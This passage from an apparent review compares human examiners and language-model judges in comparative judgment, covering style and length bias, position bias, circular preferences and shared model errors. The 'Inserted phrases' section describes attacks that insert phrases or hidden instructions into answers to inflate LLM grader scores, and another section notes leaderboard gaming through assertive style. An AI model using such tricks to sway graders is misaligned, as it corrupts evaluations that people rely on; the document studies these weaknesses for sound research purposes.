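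Benton and Gallacher's design would adapt easily to models. If a model made 1,000 comparisons of 100 essays, the same number of calls would let it score every essay ten times, with the same criteria in the prompt. The researcher would derive a pseudo-comparison to match each real one, taking both scores from the same round of scoring, and see whether the real comparisons or the pseudo-comparisons gave the better scale. The test should also include the plain average of the ten scores.

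Even with the same number of calls, comparison would have a slight advantage, because 1,000 comparisons involve 2,000 essay readings and 1,000 scores involve only 1,000. Scoring an essay ten times is also no better than scoring it once if the model gives the same score every time, while 1,000 comparisons involve many different pairs. To get scores that vary, the researcher could change the wording of the prompt or use several models, and do the same for the comparisons.

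The essays should come with an outside measure of quality, such as the same pupils' marks for other work, and their quality should not be correlated with their length. Pairwise prompts may strengthen a model's preference for length or style, which would make comparison look more accurate on any set where the better essays are longer.

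## Length, style and other features that sway comparative judges

Judges who share a bias agree with one another, so a reliability figure can't show which features they are responding to. Researchers have asked judges for their reasons and watched them work, but the most direct evidence comes from changing one feature of a script and measuring how far the script moves on the scale.

### How examiners choose between scripts

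In a 2019 study of academic writing, van Daal and colleagues collected judges' explanations of their choices. Chambers and Cunningham (2022) report in *Exploring the Validity of Comparative Judgement* that the explanations together covered everything the essays were supposed to demonstrate, but individual judges differed in how much of it they mentioned. Whitehouse (2012) had judges make a note after each comparison of geography essays, and the notes used the language of the mark schemes. These results are more encouraging for a panel than for a single judge, who may attend to only part of what matters.

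However, the reasons judges give are weak evidence of what sways them. Bramley (2012), in *The effect of manipulating features of examinees' scripts on their perceived quality*, points out that judges may not know what influenced them and are unlikely to admit that handwriting did.

In *How do judges in Comparative Judgement exercises make their judgements?* (Leech and Chambers, 2022), a researcher watched ten examiners for 30 to 40 minutes each as they ranked physical education scripts in packs of four and thought aloud. They were instructed not to re-mark the scripts, but seven consulted the mark scheme anyway, and three added up marks. One of those three ranked the scripts purely on the totals, without comparing them with one another. Only one examiner judged entirely by overall impression. That examiner had also noticed a position bias and started each pack with a different script, because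 otherwise "you end up with all the A's being number ones".

Some comparative judges are in effect marking the scripts, so an experiment that compares comparative judgment with marking may understate the difference between them. The physical education paper consisted mostly of short questions, which are easy to mark and add up. In surveys of 108 judges across several subjects, Leech and Chambers found that re-marking was somewhat more common on papers of this kind. Many judges also said they gave more weight to the longer questions, so a pupil who does well on those could be judged better than a pupil with a higher total mark.

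### Changing one feature at a time

Bramley tested such influences with 40 chemistry scripts, each worth up to 60 marks. Volunteers copied out every script twice in the same handwriting, once as the pupil wrote it and once with a single feature changed in a way that did not affect the total mark. Six senior examiners ranked the scripts in packs of four. Each examiner saw both versions of every script but was not told that there were two.

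Chambers and Cunningham ran a similar experiment with the ten examiners whom Leech and Chambers describe. They changed 40 physical education scripts, again from a 60-mark paper, and each examiner saw only one version of each. Both studies used ten scripts per feature and converted the movement on the scale into approximate marks:

| Change to the script | Chemistry | Physical education |
|---|---|---|
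| Better spelling, punctuation and grammar | +1.1 | +1.3 |
| Blanks in place of wrong answers | −2.1 | −5.2 |
| Handwriting that is easier to read | – | +4.7 |
| Fewer crossings-out and insertions | – | +1.0 |
| More of the marks from harder questions | +1.4 | – |
| More of the marks from "good chemistry" questions | +1.6 | – |

Blanks had the largest effect in both experiments. A marker gives zero for either a blank or a wrong answer, but comparative judges treated the blank as worse. In physical education the difference was 1.04 logits, so the version with wrong answers would beat the version with blanks about 74 per cent of the time. Judges can see a blank at a glance, and they may take it as a sign of a gap in the pupil's knowledge or a lack of effort. When Bramley asked the chemistry examiners, two said blanks gave a worse impression than wrong answers and two said the opposite, which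 is another reason not to rely on what judges report.

The chemistry result for blanks is less certain than Bramley's p-value of 0.004 indicates, because the effect varied a good deal from script to script. Widening the margin of error to allow for that variation would raise the p-value to about 0.08. This may be why Chambers and Cunningham, who cite an earlier conference version of the study, describe the effect as not statistically significant.

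The handwriting result falls just short of significance (p = 0.054), with a 95 per cent interval from about zero to nine marks. Some of the effect may be legitimate, since a judge can't give credit for an illegible answer. But one examiner admitted that neat writing could make a judge feel positive towards a script, which has nothing to do with legibility.

Ten scripts per feature are too few to support Chambers and Cunningham's conclusion that spelling and untidiness did not influence the judges, or their claim that the evidence on spelling is strong. For untidiness, their interval runs from a loss of six marks to a gain of eight, so the experiment could easily have missed an important effect. For spelling, both studies found a gain of about one mark. Neither gain was significant, but together they are at least as consistent with a small effect as with none.

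Markers did not mark the altered scripts in either experiment, so neither shows whether people are more easily swayed when they compare than when they mark. Chambers and Cunningham cite studies from 1983 and 1998 in which handwriting had no effect on trained markers at British examination boards. But Nagl reports that grades in law rise with length, legible handwriting and legal jargon. Benton and Gallacher found that length mattered about equally to comparisons and marks of the same essays. Clearly, marking does not protect people from irrelevant features in general, although a strict mark scheme might protect them from some.

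### Whether choices or marks say more about the pupil

If irrelevant features often decide comparisons, judges' choices should be less closely related to pupils' achievement elsewhere than marks are. Gill (2022), in *The concurrent validity of Comparative Judgement outcomes compared with marks*, tested this on data from ten earlier exercises, divided into 20 datasets. For each pair of scripts that examiners had compared, he derived a pseudo-comparison from the original marks. He then checked whether the examiners' choices or the pseudo-comparisons agreed better with the candidates' marks on other papers in the same qualification.

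The pseudo-comparisons did better than the examiners' choices in 16 of the 20 datasets. In one English language exercise, for example, the pseudo-comparisons had a correlation of 0.66 with the difference between the two candidates' other marks, compared with 0.57 for the examiners' choices. Three of the four exceptions came from the same geography paper. Many of the datasets share scripts and judges, so the count of 16 out of 20 makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

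The test put marks at a disadvantage because different people had usually marked the two scripts in a pair. Differences in their severity therefore did not cancel, as they do when one judge compares both scripts. The test may also have favoured marks, because the other papers were marked in the ordinary way. Gill suggests that examiners may reward different skills when they compare, or that quick choices may be less accurate. A tendency to penalise blanks or poor handwriting could be part of either explanation, but the data can't show how much it contributed.

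Combining many choices into a scale did not always predict the other marks as well as the original marks did. Four of the exercises had enough comparisons to fit a scale, and in three of them the scale did worse than the original marks. In the English language exercise above, the correlations were 0.77 for the scale and 0.84 for the original marks.

### Misleading answers

Two studies of language models gave a judge the same answers both one at a time and in pairs, which the experiments on examiners did not do. The earlier study, *The Comparative Trap* (Jeong, Park and colleagues, 2024), used 319 pairs from LLMBar, a test in which one answer follows the instructions and the other doesn't but looks better. It also used 1,131 human judgments of ordinary answers from MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions put to various chatbots. The table shows how often four judges agreed with people about which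 answer was better.

| Judge | Misleading answers, scoring | Misleading answers, comparing | Ordinary answers, scoring | Ordinary answers, comparing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 52.4% | 36.1% | 51.6% | 60.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 78.1% | 68.0% | 61.7% | 67.2% |
| GPT-4 | 82.8% | 77.7% | 54.6% | 67.9% |
| GPT-4o | 87.8% | 85.9% | 52.3% | 69.4% |

All four judges did worse on the misleading pairs and better on the ordinary ones when they compared answers, so the best method depends on how often attractive but faulty answers turn up in practice. GPT-3.5 Turbo chose the misleading answer nearly two-thirds of the time, which is worse than guessing. GPT-4o did less than two points worse on misleading pairs when comparing, which suggests that stronger models may largely avoid the problem. But these models are all old now, and four are too few to establish a trend.

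The advantage of comparison over scoring on ordinary answers may be partly an artefact of how ties were counted. On MT-Bench, two answers with the same score counted as a tie, which was an error whenever people preferred one of them. On LLMBar, Jeong and colleagues used finer scores, averaging the possible scores weighted by the probability the model gave each one, so ties were less of a problem.

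They also examined why comparison went wrong by having a model explain the strengths and weaknesses of both answers before choosing. They then read 100 explanations that led to the wrong choice. In 64 of them, the model had correctly described what was wrong with the answer it chose, so it could often find the fault but did not give it enough weight.

Their remedy is to have the model analyse each answer without seeing the other, then give it both analyses when it compares them. This raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on misleading pairs from 68.0 to 78.1 per cent, the same as its accuracy when scoring. When the model wrote separate analyses with both answers in view, accuracy rose only to 68.7 per cent, so the gain came from hiding the other answer during the analysis. On ordinary pairs, the remedy lowered GPT-4o-mini's accuracy by about three points and made no real difference to GPT-4o's.

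### Answers rewritten in a different style

In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) changed the style of existing answers, much as Bramley changed scripts. They took pairs of answers from MT-Bench and recorded which one each judge preferred. They then told OpenAI's o3-mini to rewrite the losing answer to be more assertive, more wordy and complex, or more flattering, without changing the facts or correcting mistakes. They counted a flip if the judge now preferred the rewritten answer.

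| Style added | Flips when comparing | Flips when scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Assertive | 35.5% | 9.0% |
| Wordy and complex | 35.2% | 9.3% |
| Flattering | 34.9% | 9.7% |

These are averages for four open-weight judges, two from Meta's Llama family and two from Alibaba's Qwen family. Model size barely affected the results. Average flip rates ranged from 32 to 38 per cent for comparison and from 9 to 10 per cent for scoring. The judges saw each pair in both orders, so position bias is unlikely to explain the gap between comparison and scoring.

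Oddly, three very different styles had almost exactly the same effect, possibly because o3-mini improved the answers whatever style it was adding. Some of the original answers came from much weaker models, such as Alpaca-13B, and a clearer version of a weak answer may deserve to win. A control in which o3-mini rewrote the answers without adding any of these styles would show how many flips come from the rewriting itself.

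Style also affected rankings. Tripathi and colleagues made the answers of the three lowest-ranked chatbots more assertive and ranked all the chatbots again. The three rose sharply when the judge compared answers but moved less when it scored each answer separately. A developer could climb a leaderboard by making a model's answers more assertive without otherwise improving them.

### Why style can decide a close pair

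The proposed explanation is that two answers to the same question are often similar in substance, so a judge who has to pick a winner goes by the most visible difference, which is style. Jeong and colleagues add that people do something similar, citing 1970s psychology research in which people simplified complicated choices by relying on a few features.

This could happen even if comparison did nothing to increase the influence of style. Suppose a judge would place two equally good answers at 6.0 on a seven-point scale, and a confident tone adds 0.2 to one of them. If the judge scores in whole numbers, both answers get 6 and the bias is hidden, but if the judge compares them, the confident answer wins.

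Tripathi and colleagues prepared pairs of answers to questions with strict formatting rules. Both answers in each pair followed all the rules and differed only in style. They told the judges to consider only the rules. The judges gave both answers the same score in 85 to 93 per cent of cases, but when they compared the answers, they called a tie in only 2 to 7 per cent, although the prompt offered that option.

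Scoring may resist style because coarse scores hide small biases, but such scores also hide small differences in quality. This fits the poor results for scoring on ordinary answers in *The Comparative Trap*. Coarseness could also explain some of the difference in flip rates, since a rewritten answer that only tied with its rival did not count as a flip.

But the example can't explain everything. Tripathi and colleagues also prepared more assertive answers that broke one, two or all three of the formatting rules, and had two large models judge them. When the models compared answers, the assertive tone made them much less likely to prefer the one that followed the rules, especially if the other broke only one or two. The tone made almost no difference when they scored answers. The scores reflected a real difference in quality that the comparisons did not, so seeing the answers together does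 seem to have given style more weight here.

### Inserted phrases

By contrast, Nagl cites research in which comparison resisted some attacks on language model judges better than scoring did. These attacks leave an answer's style alone and insert a short phrase that raises its score, whatever the answer says. Scoring with a rubric does not reliably protect against inserted text. In another study that Nagl reviews, instructions hidden in an answer succeeded in 56.9 per cent of attacks on graders that used rubrics.

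These findings are hard to explain if a phrase simply makes the answer that contains it look better, because a phrase that raised an answer's score from 3 to 6 on a seven-point scale should also make that answer win most comparisons. The phrase must therefore have a smaller effect when the judge also sees a rival answer.

The phrase may work by making the judge more lenient, so that it gives a high score to whatever it is reading. In a comparison, both answers are in the same prompt, so leniency towards both cancels out, as a human judge's severity does. Confident or elaborate prose is different because it belongs to only one answer and looks like a merit of that answer. Or the inserted phrase may look out of place beside a clean answer. Inserting the phrase in the prompt but outside both answers could test these explanations. If it works through leniency, it should still raise scores but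 leave comparisons unchanged.

Comparison is more vulnerable to manipulation when developers can tune the style of their answers, as on a public leaderboard, but scoring may be more vulnerable when someone can insert text into an answer to influence the grader.

### Where the human and model evidence meet

People and language models both respond to features that the mark scheme does not reward or that they were told to ignore. Examiners penalised blank answers, and models favoured an assertive tone even when told to check only formatting.

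The evidence that comparing makes judges more susceptible to these features comes only from language models. The experiments on examiners measured only comparisons, as did the JudgmentBench test that made the weaker answers longer. Benton and Gallacher's result for length comes closest to testing both methods on people, and it gives no sign that comparison makes them more susceptible. However, the essays already differed in length, and a longer essay may also be a better one.

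None of these studies gave the same altered work to both people and models, so we can't tell which are more easily swayed. A loss of five marks for blanks and a flip rate of 35 per cent measure different things. A direct comparison would have people and models compare and score the same originals and altered versions. It couldn't test the effect of handwriting on a model that read typed text, but it could test how blanks, spelling, length and tone affect both people and models.

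## Whether language model judges meet the assumptions of the measurement model

The Bradley–Terry model can turn almost any set of choices into a scale. The distances on that scale are meaningful only if the judge's choices do not depend on which script comes first, fit a single ranking, vary when scripts are close in quality, and are independent of one another. Researchers tested language models on these conditions in 2025 and 2026, but seldom ran the same tests on people.

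### When the scripts change places

Shibata and Miyamura asked five models to compare the same pairs of student essays in both orders. The table shows how often the verdict changed when the order did, and how well the TOEFL11 scores agreed with human marks when calculated from one order or both.

| Model | Verdicts changed, ASAP | Verdicts changed, TOEFL11 | Kappa on TOEFL11, one order | Kappa on TOEFL11, both orders |
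|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 42.8% | 51.4% | 0.510 | 0.536 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 28.8% | 39.0% | 0.588 | 0.608 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 21.6% | 23.8% | 0.628 | 0.633 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.8% | 10.5% | 0.664 | 0.658 |
| GPT-4o | 10.4% | 17.0% | 0.648 | 0.645 |

If a model gave conflicting verdicts on the two orders of a pair, Shibata and Miyamura counted the pair as a tie. This helped the two least consistent models a little and made no real difference to the others. The gains were small partly because the original order within each pair was random. Each essay already came first about as often as it came second, so position bias added noise but did not favour particular essays. Using both orders also takes twice as many calls, and the extra calls could have been used for new pairs.

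Comparable human figures are hard to get, because an examiner who sees the same two essays again will probably remember the first choice.

Position bias differs a great deal between models. *BayesJudge* (2026) had three models compare pairs of summaries in both orders. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose whichever summary came second both times for 794 pairs, and whichever came first for only one. The corresponding counts were 273 and 27 for GPT-4o-mini, and 68 and 38 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The estimated biases towards the second position were 2.35 for Claude Haiku 4.5, 0.57 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.11 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. If these are in logits, the models would choose the second of two equally good summaries 91, 64 and 53 per cent of the time, respectively.

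Averaging the results from both orders stops a position bias from favouring either script, but it also shrinks the estimated gap between them. Suppose script A is 1 logit better than script B, so A would win 73 per cent of the time without the bias, and the judge favours the second position by 2.35 logits. A then wins 97 per cent of the time when it comes second and 21 per cent when it comes first. The average is 59 per cent, which the Bradley–Terry model converts to a gap of 0.35 logits.

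The bias shrinks small gaps by a larger proportion than large ones, so close scripts look closer than they should relative to the others. A true gap of 3 logits shrinks to 1.56, about half its size, while a gap of 1 shrinks to about a third. If every gap shrank by the same proportion, the shrinkage would not matter, because the unit of the scale is arbitrary. The problem nearly disappears with GPT-4o-mini's smaller bias, which reduces a gap of 1 logit only to 0.93.

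*DIAL* (2026) points to an alternative that statisticians have had since the 1970s, which is to give the Bradley–Terry model a term for order. In its simplest form, with b as the advantage of coming first:

log odds that A beats B = S_A − S_B + b, when A comes first

log odds that A beats B = S_A − S_B − b, when A comes second

The program estimates b along with the positions. If b is the same for every pair, the distances no longer shrink. However, *DIAL* cites evidence that sensitivity to order varies between judges and tasks, so a value estimated on summaries may be wrong for essays.

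Neither method shows which script is better when the verdict depends on the order. In *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026), four models judged pairs of answers from JudgeBench, a test set that records which answer is better. When a model's verdict stayed the same after the answers were swapped, it was correct for 60 to 69 per cent of pairs. When it changed, the verdict from the first order was correct for 47 to 51 per cent, no better than guessing. Swapping the order therefore identifies the least reliable verdicts, but about a third of the stable ones were also wrong.

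Measured position bias also depends on how researchers read the verdict. To save money, some look at the probabilities for the model's first token (a word or part of a word) instead of letting it write its answer. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*, found that this exaggerated position bias in every condition they tested. Their three Qwen3 judges did not begin their answers with a verdict on 12 to 49 per cent of pairs. Across all those pairs, a verdict read from the first token changed with the order 89.7 per cent of the time, compared with 47.5 per cent when the judge finished its answer. Yet the judges' measured accuracy moved by less than one point in seven of ten conditions, so someone who checked only accuracy would probably miss the problem.

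### Preferences that go in a circle

Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, measured how often models prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, a pattern that no single scale can represent. They used AlpacaEval, a set of instructions with answers from many chatbots. They took three chatbots at a time and had GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo compare the answers to each instruction in pairs. They ran each pair twice in each order and averaged the probability that the judge gave to each answer.

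GPT-4-Turbo's preferences went in a circle (A over B, B over C, C over A) for 4 to 8 per cent of instructions, most often when all three chatbots were about equally good. GPT-3.5-Turbo's did so for 21 to 23 per cent, whichever chatbots it judged. A judge who tossed a coin for each pair would produce a circle 25 per cent of the time, since two of the eight possible sets of results are circular, so GPT-3.5-Turbo was close to guessing. For more than 96 per cent of instructions, at least one of its three preferences changed with the order of the answers.

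Some circles, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, are compatible with the Bradley–Terry model, because the model gives the weaker essay some chance of winning. Suppose A beats B 69 per cent of the time, B beats C 84 per cent, and A beats C 92 per cent. A judge who fits the model perfectly and compares each pair once will produce a circle about 9 per cent of the time. GPT-4-Turbo's rate is no higher. But Xu and colleagues averaged probabilities instead of recording single choices, which removes most of the chance upsets, so more of the circles they found are likely to be real conflicts.

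Position bias caused some of the circles. Compared with assigning the order at random, averaging the results from both orders reduced circles by 17 to 44 per cent for GPT-4-Turbo but slightly increased them for GPT-3.5-Turbo. GPT-4-Turbo also produced circles on instructions where none of its preferences depended on the order. Xu and colleagues suggest that it may apply different criteria to different pairs when answers are similar. Asking for step-by-step reasoning reduced position bias but led to more circles, and allowing ties increased both.

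When Xu and colleagues averaged over all the instructions, they found no circles among 20 chatbots, but the measurement model still did not fit perfectly. GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-4o were level, so they should have beaten Claude 3 Opus equally often, but GPT-4o won 68 per cent of the time and GPT-4-Turbo won 72 per cent. That error is small for ranking chatbots. Essay scoring cannot average in this way, because each essay is a single piece of work, like one answer to one instruction. Comparing an essay with many others spreads the effect of any circle but does not remove it.

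Circular preferences distort rankings more when developers compare every chatbot with a single baseline. Xu and colleagues used each of the 20 chatbots as the baseline in turn, and only 20 per cent of chatbots kept the same rank whichever baseline was used. Comparing every chatbot with every other and fitting the Bradley–Terry model brought the ranking slightly closer to that of Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on people's votes. The rank correlation, with a correction for answer length, rose from 0.950 to 0.964.

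Both language model judges are now old, and Xu and colleagues do not report how often people's judgments form circles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Examiners rarely see enough pairs to complete many sets of three, so examination boards look for judgments that fit the scale badly instead of counting circles.

### Verdicts that never vary

If a language model judge always prefers the same item in each pair, its judgments give the order of the items but not the distances between them, as with human judges. If A beats B in all ten of their comparisons, the Bradley–Terry model has no finite best estimate of the gap. The chance of ten wins in a row is 62 per cent with a gap of 3 logits, 94 per cent with 5, and 99.95 per cent with 10. A larger gap always fits better, so the estimate grows without limit unless the program includes a penalty on large gaps.

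The estimates for a whole set of scripts are finite only if, however the scripts are divided into two groups, each group has at least one win against the other. If a model gives each pair one fixed verdict and those verdicts fit a single order, the top script has no losses, so this condition fails. With fixed verdicts, the estimates can therefore all be finite only if some verdicts form a circle (A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A), which conflicts with a single order.

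How consistently a language model repeats its verdicts depends partly on temperature, a setting that controls how randomly it chooses its words. At temperature zero, it should always choose the most probable next token and so repeat its verdict. Ayyagari (2026) tested this in *Pinned and Still Unstable* by running the same comparisons ten times at that setting. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 prompts, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 0.13 per cent of its verdicts, Gemini 2.5 Pro changed 4.9 per cent, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed 5 to 10 per cent. Ayyagari suspects causes such as rounding in the servers' arithmetic but did not test them.

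The changes were concentrated in a few comparisons. Where Gemini 2.5 Pro's verdict varied at all, about 40 per cent of its verdicts changed, which implies that it gave the same verdict all ten times in roughly seven out of eight comparisons. A judge that always chose the second answer would be perfectly repeatable. Claude Haiku 4.5, the most repeatable of Ayyagari's judges, also showed the extreme position bias in *BayesJudge*, although the tasks were different.

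Verdicts vary more at higher temperatures. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini compare 29 pairs of good answers 50 times each at temperature 1. On average, 13.6 per cent of the verdicts on a pair went against the majority. About a third of the pairs always got the same verdict, while others split almost evenly. At temperature zero, the averages fell to 2.8 per cent for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9 per cent for GPT-4.1-mini. Yagubyan also varied the order of the answers between runs, so some of this variation may come from position bias rather than chance.

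A researcher can choose how inconsistent a language model judge is by setting its temperature. For a model that answers with a single token, the temperature only sets the unit of the scale. Halving the temperature doubles the log odds of every verdict. A script that wins 69 per cent of the time at temperature 1 is 0.80 logits ahead. At 0.5, it wins 83 per cent of the time and is 1.60 logits ahead. At 0.1, the setting Shibata and Miyamura used, it would win 99.97 per cent of the time, so a researcher would need thousands of repeats to measure the gap. If the model reasons before it answers, the effect is harder to predict, because the temperature also changes the reasoning.

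It is harder to tell whether the model is uncertain about the same pairs as people, because repeated runs show how much one judge varies, not how much readers disagree. A panel divided over an experimental story may split evenly when comparing it with an ordinary one, while a model that favors such stories may choose it every time and place it far ahead.

There is some indirect evidence that variation between a model's runs is related to variation between people. Ayyagari's model judges changed their verdicts mostly on close calls. Yagubyan found more variation in writing, coding and reasoning than in knowledge questions, although the differences were not statistically significant. Neither study had people judge the same pairs. A proper test would have 50 people judge each pair once and check whether they split in the same proportions as 50 runs of the model.

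Yagubyan compares the models' 86 per cent consistency at temperature 1 with published figures for agreement between people, which are 81 per cent for MT-Bench and 66 per cent for Chatbot Arena. But the 86 per cent is a model's agreement with itself, so the closer equivalent is the agreement between Yagubyan's two models. That was 76 per cent, on a different and deliberately difficult set of answers.

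Rewording the prompt can also produce variation. Yagubyan tried two prompts with the same meaning, and the majority verdict changed in 5 of 20 cases. A researcher could treat several prompts as a panel, but would still have to show that the prompts differ in the ways examiners do.

### Errors that models share

Averaging the judgments of a panel, such as Benton and Gallacher's 17 examiners, improves accuracy because different people make different mistakes, which partly cancel out.

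The gain depends on the correlation between the judges' errors, ρ. Suppose each of k judges has an error variance of 1. The variance of their average is the sum of k variances and k(k − 1) covariances, each equal to ρ, divided by k²:

(k + k(k − 1)ρ) / k² = ρ + (1 − ρ)/k

If 20 judges are independent, ρ is zero and the variance falls to 0.05. If ρ is 0.6, the variance falls only to 0.62, about the same as with 1.6 independent judges. Adding more judges at that ρ cannot reduce the variance below 0.6.

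*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. On a leaderboard of multiple-choice questions with 71 models, this happened 60 per cent of the time on average, while random choices would have matched a third of the time. On another leaderboard with 349 models, the figure was 42 per cent, compared with 13 per cent by chance.

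Those percentages can't go into the formula, but Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well résumés suited job descriptions, a task much closer to marking. They treated the difference between a model's rating and a human rating as the model's error. The errors of two models of average accuracy from different companies correlated at about 0.65. With that correlation, averaging the ratings of 20 models would leave 67 per cent of a single model's error variance.

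The true correlation between the models' errors may be lower, because when the human rating of a résumé is wrong, every model appears to make the same mistake. If the human ratings contained as much random error as each model's ratings, that alone would produce a correlation of 0.5 between models whose own errors were unrelated.

Choosing models from different companies did not help much. Two models from the same company had a correlation only 0.02 higher on the résumés, a difference that may be due to chance. Accuracy mattered more. Kim and colleagues' regression gives a correlation of about 0.74 for two models that are both one standard deviation above average in accuracy. A researcher who replaces weak judges with strong ones therefore gets better judgments but less benefit from averaging them.

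In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models improve. They measured similarity by how much more often two models agree than would be expected by chance given their accuracy. Nine models then judged, without an answer key, whether other models' answers were correct. Judges gave higher scores to models that were more similar to them, with an average correlation of 0.84 between score and similarity. Some of the higher scores were deserved, since a model similar to a good judge is likely to be good too. But when Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge.

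In one case, Qwen2.5-72B judged 71 per cent of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, to be correct, and 67 per cent of those from Llama-3.1-70B. But on multiple-choice versions of the questions, the Llama model got 51 per cent right and Qwen2.5-7B got 41 per cent. Direct comparison would not remove this bias, because the bias favours one of the two answers, whereas a judge's severity affects both.

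### The Cambridge report on AI marking

The most relevant evidence for essays comes from *AI in University Assessment*, a 2026 report by OpRaise, a project led from the University of Cambridge. Three models, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash, marked 761 psychology essays that students at three British universities had written for formal assessments. The models gave absolute marks and did not compare essays. The project chose models from different companies to reduce the risk of shared errors.

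The models agreed with one another more than they agreed with people. Every pair of models had a kappa above 0.74, but the kappa between their combined marks and the human marks was 0.61 at Cambridge, 0.42 at Nottingham and 0.33 at Manchester Metropolitan. OpRaise also gives a reliability of 0.91 for the three models together. This is probably the reliability of their average mark, since averaging three markers whose marks correlate at about 0.77 would give that figure.

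Differences in severity lower kappa, but they explain little of the disagreement with people. The rank correlations, which depend on the order of the essays alone, were only slightly higher than kappa, at 0.65, 0.50 and 0.36.

Another possible explanation is that the models are accurate and the human marks are noisy. If a single human mark has a reliability of 0.58, as in Benton and Gallacher's study, even a perfect marker would correlate with it at only about 0.76. Accurate models could then agree with one another more than with people. OpRaise considers the Cambridge figure close to what two human markers would achieve, so noise may explain much of the gap there. Noise is a less convincing explanation for Manchester Metropolitan, where the correlation was less than half of 0.76.

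OpRaise also found errors that all three models shared. They gave middling marks too often, so they undermarked the best essays and overmarked the worst. Their marks also rose with essay length, sentence complexity and range of vocabulary, though by different amounts, while the human marks were hardly related to any of these. Combining the three models did not remove the bias towards the middle, which is what the formula predicts for an error that every judge shares. ai@cam, the Cambridge body that funded the project, describes the models' accuracy as moderate at best, with the models and the human markers awarding the same degree class for 35 to 63 per cent of essays.

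Comparison might help when a model marks every essay near the middle of the scale, because the model can still put the essays in the right order, and comparison uses only the order. It would not correct a preference for long essays.

Repeated marks from one model share even more of their error. Suppose a model's marks correlate at 0.65 with the human marks, as the combined marks did at Cambridge. Then 58 per cent of their variance (1 − 0.65²) is unrelated to the human marks. OpRaise had the models mark 100 of the essays again over five days. For GPT-5.4, the least repeatable of the three, about 3 per cent of the variance changed between runs. The other 55 of the 58 points are the same in every run, so ρ is about 0.95, and averaging 20 runs would remove only 5 per cent of the error. Even if half of the mismatch came from errors in the human marks, ρ would be about 0.9.

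### Severity when there is only one judge

A single model with a fixed prompt should judge every script with the same severity. Unless its severity drifts, there are almost no differences in severity for comparison to cancel out.

That is an inference from the algebra. Neither OpRaise nor Ayyagari set out to test it, but their figures support it. When OpRaise repeated the marking over five days, 99 per cent of Gemini 3 Flash's marks, 98 per cent of Claude Opus 4.6's and 84 per cent of GPT-5.4's were identical. In Ayyagari's study, Gemini 2.5 Pro's average score on MT-Bench was 9.58 out of 10 and barely changed over ten runs.

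Some models do score more severely than others. Ayyagari found that scores on MT-Bench varied by about two points depending on which model was the judge. Comparison would regain its advantage if several models shared the scoring and each saw different answers, or if a company replaced its model halfway through. But if each model scores a large random batch, it is easier to subtract the model's average from its scores, as with human markers.

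If severity is constant, any remaining advantage of comparison must have another source. Comparison might allow finer distinctions between good answers, since scores that average 9.58 out of 10 leave little room to separate them.

### What a high SSR means for a model

Scale separation reliability (SSR) treats a single model's preferences as real differences between scripts, so a high value shows that the model is consistent with itself, not that it agrees with people.

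Suppose the positions on a model's scale have a variance of 2.25. Of this, 1.20 reflects quality as people see it, 0.69 comes from the model's own preferences, and 0.36 is measurement error. SSR is (1.20 + 0.69) / 2.25, or 0.84, which looks good. The correlation with a perfectly reliable human scale is √(1.20 / 2.25), or 0.73. If more comparisons removed all the measurement error, SSR would rise to 1, but the correlation with the human scale would rise only to 0.80.

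Repeated verdicts can raise SSR without adding evidence. If a model at temperature zero judges every pair ten times and gives the same verdict each time, the program counts this as ten times as much data. The positions stay the same, but their squared standard errors fall to a tenth. The measurement error in the example drops from 0.36 to 0.036, and SSR rises from 0.84 to 0.98. Researchers should therefore count identical repeats once.

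Repeated runs at a higher temperature reduce only random error. Yagubyan calculated that a majority vote needs 11 runs, on average, to have a 95 per cent chance of matching the majority of 50 runs. Those 11 runs show which answer the model gives most often, but that answer may still be wrong.

Ayyagari listed 15 pairs of chatbots in which one was expected to beat the other, for example because it was a newer or larger version. Gemini 2.5 Pro confirmed 12 of these expectations in all ten runs, but only 8 held for every model that judged them. Rerunning Gemini 2.5 Pro alone would not have revealed that the other four depended on the judge.

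A researcher can get something like split-half reliability by giving half the comparisons to one model and half to another. The result would probably still overstate agreement with people, since OpRaise's models agreed with one another at above 0.74 and with human markers at 0.33 to 0.61. To find out how far a model's scale matches human judgment, the researcher needs people to judge a sample of the same scripts.

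## Comparative judgment by language models in school assessment

No More Marking sold human comparative judgment to schools for nearly ten years before it added language model judges in 2025. By February 2026 it had used the combined system on nearly half a million pieces of writing by pupils aged 5 to 16, according to its *Solving marking at scale!* (2026). This appears to be the largest transfer of the method from people to models in schools. Nearly all the figures below come from the company, which sells the service.

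### How the company came to trust models

No More Marking began by asking a model to mark one piece of writing at a time. *Can you find the AI howler?* reports that the model often agreed with the average mark from a large group of teachers but disagreed in a significant minority of cases, and that some of those decisions were "absolutely baffling". *Updates from our AI assessment projects* reports that the model's marks correlated at only 0.5 with pupils' scores on other assessments, while human comparison usually reaches 0.7 or more.

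Those two figures don't isolate the effect of comparing, because the human scales pool about twenty readings of each script. In its February 2026 review, No More Marking attributes its progress less to better models than to the falling price of standard ones, which lets it have each piece judged many times. Benton and Gallacher similarly attributed much of the success of human panels to repeated judging.

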